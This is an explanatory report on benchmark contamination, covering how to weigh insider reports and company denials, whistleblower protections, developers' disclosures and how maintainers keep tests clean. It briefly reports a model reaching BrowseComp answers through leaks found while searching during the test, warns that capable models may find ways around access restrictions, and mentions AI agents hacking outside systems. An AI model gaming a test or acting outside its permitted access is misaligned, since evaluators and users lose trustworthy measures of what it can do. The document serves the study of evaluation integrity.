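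Details make an insider's report more credible if others can check them and an outsider could not easily have known them. An outsider could easily have known about Pineau's departure, so that detail does not help. The name of a dataset, the date it was added to the training mix, or the number of copies would help if the developer's records later confirmed it.

A resigning employee may accuse a company because of a grudge, and an executive may deny the accusation to protect the company. A statement that damages the speaker's own interests is usually more believable, which is one reason to trust what Epoch AI said about access and the Soofi S developers' account of their error.

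Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent. Twenty news stories based on the same forum post count as one report, and so do the accounts of two employees who both heard the story from a third. The table applies these criteria to the main statements in the two cases.

| Statement | First-hand knowledge | What it claims | Can outsiders check it? | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
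| Anonymous post on Llama 4 | Unknown | Leaders suggested adding test sets | Only details that were already public | Unknown |
| Al-Dahle's denial | Plausible, as head of the organisation | Meta did not train on test sets | No | Defending the company and his own team |
| Yu's denial | Yes, for the stage he led | The team did not overfit to test sets | In part, with new questions | Defending his own work |
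| LeCun's statement | Probably little | The team used different models for different benchmarks | Yes, for LMArena | Leaving after disagreements |
| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | Yes, as a party to the contract | OpenAI had most problems and solutions | Only with the contract | Against its own interest |

Silence from other employees is harder to interpret. Many people worked on Llama 4, and LeCun said that a lot of them had left, so one might expect more to come forward if the charge were true. But potential witnesses may fear for their careers or be bound by confidentiality agreements, and legal protection for people who speak up is uneven.

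### Combining a report with a test

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change a judgement that already takes account of a statistical test:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the charge is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose that, before any evidence, there is a 10% chance that a developer knowingly trained on test items, or odds of 1 to 9. A statistical test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate then gives a positive result. This result is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times more likely if the developer knowingly did this, so the odds rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If an insider then reports the same, and such a report is three times more likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to 48 to 9, or 84%.

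The last step assumes that the report is independent of the test. Suppose that without any publicity such a report would appear in 15% of cases where the charge is true and 5% where it is false, which gives the ratio of three. Now suppose the positive test is public and the suspicion prompts somebody to post an invented story in 30% of cases, whether or not the charge is true. At least one report would then appear in 40.5% of true cases (1 − 0.85 × 0.70) and 33.5% of false ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.70). The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the probability rises only from 64% to 68%. If the public suspicion prompted every report, true or false, the probability would stay at 64%.

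The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that a model is contaminated only if its developer intended it. If 30% of the models whose developers did nothing deliberate were contaminated by accident, the test would flag 80% of those and 5% of the rest, or 27.5% of the whole group. A positive result would then be only 2.9 times as likely when the developer contaminated the model deliberately as when it didn't.

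| Evidence | If no contamination is accidental | If 30% of innocent developers' models are contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Positive test | 64% | 24% |
| Positive test and independent report | 84% | 49% |
| Positive test and report partly prompted by suspicion | 68% | 28% |
| Positive test and report wholly prompted by suspicion | 64% | 24% |

In the more realistic column, deliberate training remains fairly unlikely even after a positive result from a good test, because the test can't distinguish intent from accident. A credible report from an insider who can tell the difference therefore adds more evidence there than a second test that only confirms the benchmark items were in the training data.

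A company's denial is usually weak evidence. If companies deny the charge in 90% of cases where it is false and 80% of cases where it is true, a denial lowers the 84% probability to 83%. A detailed denial supported by records would be much stronger evidence, because a guilty company would find it hard to produce.

There is no positive test result for Llama 4, and the anonymous post appeared after users had begun to complain about the models. Even if the post were independent of those complaints and three times as likely to appear if true as if false, it would raise a 10% prior probability that leaders made the suggestion to only 25%. If staff carry out half of such suggestions, the probability that leaders made this one and staff carried it out would be about 12%.

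These inputs are invented, and a higher prior would give a higher figure. A genuine, dated training configuration that listed the test files would matter far more than the choice of prior. If such a document were 50 times more likely to surface if the charge is true than if it is false, it alone would raise the probability from 10% to 85%.

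## Legal protection for people who report benchmark misconduct

None of the laws discussed here specifically forbids training a model on a benchmark's test set. An employee who reports it is legally protected only if the company broke some other rule, such as a ban on misleading customers, or created a serious danger.

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California finds 400 questions from a public mathematics benchmark, with their answers, in a post-training dataset. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing. The company then advertises the model's score on that benchmark to customers and investors, and the engineer considers going to the authorities.

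### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since.

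The act's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of a critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who prepares mathematics data may well not qualify, although the definition is unclear. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone who works on information security, or it could cover only part of the safety team.

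A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

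A false mathematics score falls far below this threshold. Investors might lose over a billion dollars when it was exposed, but the act does not count a fall in share value as property damage. CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI system could overload a regional power grid. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the act did not even cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside systems.

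The score probably doesn't violate SB 53's other rules either. Developers must publish a report on each new model, but that report doesn't have to include ordinary benchmark scores. The act bans materially false or misleading statements only when they concern catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own safety framework.

### Misleading customers

Consumer protection law fits the engineer's case better. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and a claim can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to mislead. California's false advertising law covers statements that a seller knows, or should know with reasonable care, to be misleading. A company that presents a contaminated score as evidence of mathematical ability might break both laws if the score influences customers' choices. The company could reply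 that the model did answer those questions correctly, or that nobody buys a model because of one benchmark.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, reproduced by Shouse Law, protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of state or federal law. An engineer therefore does not have to prove that the violation occurred. They may report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the attorney general must also run a whistleblower hotline.

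The engineer's case for protection becomes much stronger once the company advertises the score. When the engineer first finds the test questions in the training data, the company has not yet misled anyone, and the team might still remove them or decide not to publish the score. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. This could help if a manager asked the engineer to add the questions so that the company could advertise a misleading score.

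A dismissed engineer must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. California also presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the engineer within 90 days of the report (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). The engineer can sue for damages and receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but there is no reward for the report itself.

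The Federal Trade Commission Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so an engineer elsewhere in the United States would depend largely on state law. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

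### Misleading investors

Only securities law offers whistleblowers a substantial reward. If a tip leads the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose more than $1 million in penalties, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

The difficulty is showing that the false score amounts to securities fraud. To violate the main anti-fraud rule, a statement must be false or misleading, matter to a reasonable investor, and be made knowingly or recklessly in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as public ones. A contaminated score in a presentation to investors would make a much stronger case than the same score in a blog post, and accidental contamination that nobody had noticed would probably not violate the rule.

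Two federal laws protect employees who report such fraud:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but mainly at publicly traded companies and their contractors.
- The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but only to employees who reported to the SEC before the company retaliated.

Neither law is likely to protect an engineer who works at a private company and has only told a manager. Narrow definitions of who is covered have excluded whistleblowers before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company.

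### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. It covers contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees. The AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Directive already covered breaches of consumer protection law, so it could also protect someone who reports misleading advertising.

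The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, runs an online reporting channel. It is open to people professionally connected to the providers of such models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that reports can be anonymous. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

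It is unclear whether what the engineer discovered would infringe the AI Act. Providers must keep technical documentation on their training and testing data, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also document evaluation results. Leaving known contamination out of this documentation might be a breach, but the act has no specific rule on test sets. The act also excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, according to the text archived by AGORA. However, the Directive protects reports of breaches that are very likely to happen, so the engineer might not have to wait for the model's release before reporting.

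The EU AI Office has had formal enforcement powers since August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. An engineer in California could send the office a report but might have little protection in practice, because the EU Whistleblower Directive works through the national laws of EU countries.

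### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a federal protection specifically for AI workers. The bill was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred to a committee. Congress has not passed it, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. If it does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

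The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. The report would have to concern a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The engineer could therefore rely on the bill if they reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law by deceiving customers or investors. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

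Outside evaluators would often have no protection against the AI company whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues point out that these evaluators usually work for a separate organisation, even though they may discover that the company has reported its results selectively. A similar gap could affect people who write benchmarks, such as the contractor who worked on Epoch AI's FrontierMath dataset and disclosed that OpenAI had funded it.

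A separate draft bill, not yet formally introduced, could change whistleblower protections in California. The contents list of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. That might displace parts of SB 53.

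### When the contaminated test is a safety evaluation

Now suppose the engineer finds that the training data includes 300 prompts from the company's test of whether its model refuses to help with biological weapons, each paired with a refusal. After training, the model refuses 99% of those prompts but only 80% of new ones. The company publishes the 99% figure as evidence that its safeguards work.

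If the company is a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The 99% figure could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Covered employees could report the figure under SB 53, and other employees could report it under section 1102.5 as a suspected violation of state law.

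The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so publishing the figure before anyone had noticed the contamination might not break the law. Repeating the figure after the engineer had told management about the contamination would be much harder for the company to defend.

Training on the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge would make a model look more dangerous. A regulator would probably be less concerned about that than about an inflated refusal rate, which would make a model look safer.

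| Law | Contaminated mathematics test | Contaminated safety test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No protection | Protects covered employees if the result misleads about catastrophic risk |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protects any employee who reasonably suspects unlawful deception | Protects any employee who reasonably suspects a breach of SB 53 |
| US securities law | Depends on whether the score misled investors | Depends on whether the result misled investors |
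| EU Directive | Possible, through consumer law or the AI Act | More likely, because providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Would require a suspected breach of federal law | Would require a suspected breach of federal law, or a danger the company failed to address |

The federal bill covers only violations of federal law, so a breach of California's SB 53 would not count by itself.

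### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

A company can generally forbid its employees to publish its datasets or describe them to journalists, but it has much less power to stop them from reporting suspected crimes or other violations to the authorities. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and section 1102.5 bans company policies that do the same to any employee. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

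A company could argue that its post-training data is a trade secret, and California Labor Code section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action over a breach of trade-secret confidentiality. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. Federal law also gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but that immunity does not by itself prevent the company from dismissing them. An engineer who finds benchmark questions in a training file would take less risk by describing the file and the matching questions than by copying the whole dataset.

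Another California provision, *Cal. Labor Code § 232.5* (Counsel Stack), stops employers from banning disclosures about working conditions. It is unlikely to protect someone who discloses a list of training questions, because such a list is hardly a working condition and the provision excludes trade secrets.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong one, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Even an unenforceable agreement can deter someone who cannot afford a legal dispute, so Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to ban such restrictions before anyone makes a report.

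A public post like the anonymous one about Llama 4 falls outside the reporting channels in SB 53, section 1102.5 and the federal bill. The EU Directive protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the required time.

### Arguments over wider protection

Supporters of wider protection argue that employees see risks that the law does not yet cover. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The same argument applies to test-set training, which insiders are best placed to recognise.

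Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning, not on who receives it. Such a rule would help an engineer who reported to the wrong agency or went to a journalist after a manager ignored the problem. It would also make trade secrets harder to protect, since a company cannot make a dataset secret again once it is public. Confidential reports carry less of this risk. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on.

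The risk of false accusations is a more serious objection to protecting people who report benchmark misconduct than to protecting those who report many other kinds. An engineer may mistake a benchmark's official training questions for its test questions, or find test questions in a dataset that the company never trained on. Researchers also disagree about whether rephrased questions count as contamination. A law that banned "benchmark misconduct" without defining it could lead to lawsuits over these disagreements.

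Protecting an employee from dismissal does not require anyone to accept the accusation. An investigator can check the dataset and training records confidentially, and the reasonable-belief standard excludes claims with no sensible basis. The EU Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

Stronger penalties for retaliation are easier to justify. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum civil penalty of $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal maximum of 1%, or $5 million for the same company. They would also remove the bill's requirement that a company failed to respond appropriately to a danger, because the company could point to a token response. In the safety-test example, the company might delete the 300 prompts from its next dataset but leave the 99% figure on its website.

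A narrower reform could protect confidential reports to a regulator about materially false evaluation results, whatever the subject of the test. An engineer who reported an inflated mathematics score would then be protected without having to argue that it violated advertising or securities law, and would not have to make the dataset public. Lawmakers would still have to decide when an inflated score is materially false. A half-point error caused by a few leaked questions should probably not count, but one that moves a model from fourth place to first might.

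## What developers disclose and what benchmark maintainers do

In 2024 most developers published benchmark scores without reporting how many of the test items were in their models' training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results released before September of that year. Only nine developers gave readers enough information to judge the overlap. Four had open training data that anyone could search, and five had published an analysis of the overlap for their models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's model). The models from the other 21 included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

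The standard was low because the researchers did not judge the quality of the analyses. Three of the nine developers supplied information only after the researchers contacted them. GPT-4 met the standard, and OpenAI had reported no contamination on a test of programming problems. Yet the model solved all ten of a set of these problems from before 2021 and none of a set of newer ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to use one protocol with shared benchmarks and scripts. Meta, Cohere and Writer were interested, but most developers had no incentive to join. Overlap figures are hard to compare without a common method, because a search for 8-grams finds some edited copies that a search for 13-grams misses.

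### What recent system cards contain

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a document describing the model and the developer's tests of it, lists three filters for training data. They removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark, documents with more than 40% overlap in runs of 20 tokens, and documents with certain canary strings. The first filter would keep a web page that works through four benchmark questions. The second might keep a long page that quotes one question, depending on whether the 40% refers to the page or the benchmark, which is unclear from the card.

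Some test material did get through. One question from AIME, the school mathematics competition, asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 miscalculated the probability as 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but wrote the correct answer, 237. The correct probability, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128, but the model never wrote down that reduction. Anthropic took the sudden correct answer as a sign of memorisation, and then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

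The card does not give the number of leaked AIME questions or a score without them. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated the score. The warning is useful, but readers cannot tell how large the effect might be.

Anthropic published a fuller analysis for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). A Claude model estimated the probability that each solution to a SWE-bench task came from memory, giving weight to word-for-word code and distinctive comments and discounting code any competent programmer would write. If a problem was suspect for any of the models compared, Anthropic dropped it for all of them to keep the problem set the same. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The method could still miss cases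 where a model remembered how a fix worked but wrote it differently. According to the summary *Section 6*, Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

| Model | Method | Threshold | Affected items | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Text matching, canary strings and manual searches | Five question-answer pairs, or 40% overlap | Some AIME questions, number not given | Not given |
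| Claude Mythos Preview | A model's estimate of memorisation | 0.7, with others for comparison | 8–15% of SWE-bench problems | Given |
| Soofi S | Check of dataset records | None needed | GPQA Diamond and three other benchmarks | Averages recalculated without GPQA |

Other warnings are much shorter. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement and commented that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic reported that memorisation checks had flagged "a subset of problems" in three versions of SWE-bench. Neither phrase specifies how many tasks were affected.

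### CursorBench and Grok 4.5

In July 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its post *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's set of coding tasks from real sessions with its editor. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the post. It wrote that the exact impact was unclear and that it had removed the data for future models.

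Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the problem, because outsiders could hardly have found it. CursorBench is an internal benchmark, so they could not search for its tasks or test whether Grok 4.5 had memorized them. The Handy AI newsletter *Model Drop* criticized the disclosure as "buried in a footnote".

Cursor did publish the score elsewhere. On 28 July, its leaderboard listed Grok 4.5 at high effort in seventh place with 66.7%, tied with Claude Opus 5 at the same setting. An asterisk led to a note about the snapshot. If contamination had added two points to each Grok 4.5 result, the model would have ranked tenth at that setting without it. Ranking a model by a score that may be inflated by an unknown amount is hard to justify, even with a warning. The warning can also get lost when others copy the results. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from this leaderboard and says it keeps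 the score, effort level, cost, token use and number of steps, but it does not mention contamination notes.

Cursor has not explained how the snapshot overlapped with the tasks. If it contained finished versions of the code that the tasks ask for, Grok 4.5 may have been trained on some of the answers. If it was older than those changes, the model would only have been trained on earlier versions of the code, a milder form of contamination. The training data also contained trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of developers working with AI agents, so Grok 4.5 would have had plenty of relevant training data even without the snapshot.

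Results on other benchmarks do not show how much the score was inflated. Handy AI reports that Grok 4.5 scored 53% on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding test, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5, a much wider gap than on CursorBench. But Grok 4.5 nearly tied with the best models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the differences may just reflect what each benchmark tests.

A fresh set of tasks would give better evidence, and Cursor has since released CursorBench 4.0, with new and longer tasks. Claude Opus 5 at high effort fell from 66.7% on the old version to 44.7% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort fell from 67.2% to 41.7%. If Grok 4.5's old score was sound, the model should get roughly 42% to 45% on the new tasks. A much lower score would suggest that the old one was inflated. But the leaderboard of 8 November omits Grok 4.5, although it lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 and Cursor's older Composer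 2.5.

### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions that require an AI agent to find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Claude's scores on it after an improved check found runs in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways, including through leaks. The check flagged 11 problems in the best result for Claude Opus 4.6, which came from several copies of the model working together.

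Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 problems again. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have been too harsh, lowering the score by about 0.9 points. Anthropic also found 11 such problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five answers were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These small corrections cover only the problems that the improved check caught.

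Filtering the training data cannot prevent this kind of leak, because the model reads the answer during the test. The public web data used to train Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025. If someone had posted a BrowseComp answer in January 2026, it could not have been in that data, but the model could still have found it by searching during the test.

Evaluators can instead restrict what the model can access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking access to GitHub, where the reference fixes are public. The evaluators warn that more capable models may find other ways around the test, and that the official version of the benchmark may lack these protections. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores for the same model only because one restricted access more tightly.

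Benchmark maintainers can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, uses about 100,000 web documents that people have checked. Every model searches the same collection, and nobody can add a leaked answer to it later. This would not help if the questions and answers were already in a model's training data, and searching a small collection is not quite the same task as searching the web.

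### Keeping tests secret or replacing them

Benchmark maintainers can keep their test items private so that web scrapers never collect them. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, has public and private items. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public data for the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation then tested the model on private puzzles, and it scored 94%. The model could not have memorised those answers from the public data, though practice on similar puzzles may well have helped.

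To test a closed model, maintainers usually have to send their questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues warn that the developer could store these questions and train later models on them. A contract could forbid this, but maintainers would find it hard to check whether the developer complied. Keeping a benchmark secret also makes its mistakes harder to find, because outsiders have to trust the organisation that wrote it. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified came to light partly because its tasks were public.

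Some maintainers encrypt the files they publish, so scrapers collect only scrambled text. This prevents most accidental contamination. But evaluators need the key, and if it is public, anyone can decrypt the questions. If even one person discusses a decrypted question on an ordinary web page, every scraper can collect it. Encryption is easy and worth using, but it serves mainly as a request not to train on the data and does little to stop a developer who ignores it.

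Replacing questions regularly limits how long a leaked one can do harm. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions at intervals. Zhang and colleagues note that this costs money and makes progress harder to follow over time. The second problem appears in CursorBench, where Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% on version 3.2 and 27.7% on version 4.0, although the model had not become worse. Maintainers can address this by running some of the same models on both versions.

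New tasks can also be contaminated if the developer trains on the code they come from. In March 2026, TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reported that Cursor refreshed its tasks regularly, which reduced the risk of contamination. Four months later, Cursor disclosed the snapshot.

Maintainers can also retire individual tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight for version 4.0, including two with public solutions and two that had become too easy to be informative. This is less disruptive than abandoning a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, but old scores on the removed tasks remain in announcements and sales material.

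### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer reliably rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

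An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the random error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with n items had only √n items. For a benchmark with 500 items and scores of 81% and 76%, this gives a standard error of about 12 points and an index of 0.85, which counts as high saturation. Using all 500 items would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an index of 0.02.

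Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation by the researchers' measure. That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of items. When the researchers used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones.

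The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because there is a 7% chance of that happening if private benchmarks saturate at the overall rate of 48%.

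Even a larger study with the same result would not show that private benchmarks are as contaminated as public ones, because models may reach similar scores on either kind by mastering the task. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If one of five closely matched models trains on the test items and pulls ahead, the gap between first and fifth place grows and the saturation index falls. The study does suggest that maintainers should not expect a private benchmark to stay useful indefinitely. Akhtar and colleagues advise them to decide in advance when they will revise or retire it.

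### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. In his example, an engineering director sees a 70% score on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director does not know that the model may have been trained on some of the tasks, or that some tests check requirements missing from the task descriptions.

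The audit trail would record leakage checks, the tests' unstated requirements and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. It would also record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the programming problems most similar to their pretraining data and those least similar to it. An overall average would hide such a gap, but a separate score isn't necessarily fairer, because some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

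A stronger argument for the proposal is that it would let others correct old scores. OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken but, according to Ganhotra, did not publish which ones. Other developers therefore cannot recalculate their scores using only the sound tasks.

He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reported a score of 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It included no results for other companies' models and no information on what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Readers cannot tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming, training on similar tasks, or test tasks that leaked into the training data.

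Audits are expensive. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which makes 1,430 reviews, or about 36 working weeks if each review takes an hour. A large company can afford this more easily than a university group, so a strict audit rule could leave fewer independent benchmarks. Publishing the tasks' unstated requirements would also help developers whose models train on the audit report. Maintainers could reduce that risk by listing the faulty tasks but withholding the details until they retire the benchmark.

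Leakage checks are the hardest part of an audit because only developers can search their training data. Leaderboard maintainers can run completion tests or compare models' results on old and new questions. A simpler audit trail could start with the result for each task, the restrictions on web access, and any overlap figures the developer has supplied. If the developer supplied none, maintainers could note that next to the score.

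### Who has to cooperate

These routine practices depend on different people from the outside tests and insider reports, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap figures | Which test items were in the training data | The developer |
| Score without suspect items | Roughly how much exposure raised the score | The developer, or an outsider with results for each item |
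| New or private test | Whether the model does as well on unfamiliar items | The maintainer, and the developer if the model is closed |
| Review of test runs | Whether the model looked up answers | Whoever ran the test |
| Outside statistical test | Signs of exposure or inflation | Often nobody, if the benchmark is public and the tester can use the model |
| Insider report | Who added the items, and whether they knew what they were | An employee or contractor with first-hand knowledge |

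Only outside tests are hard for a developer to prevent, but they have larger errors and most of them need the test items. Keeping a benchmark private therefore protects against accidental scraping but makes contamination harder for outsiders to detect. Cursor owned the benchmark and had helped to train the model, so it could find the overlap itself. When the benchmark and the training data belong to different organisations, neither can do this alone. An independent auditor with access to both could publish the number of matches without revealing the questions or the data.
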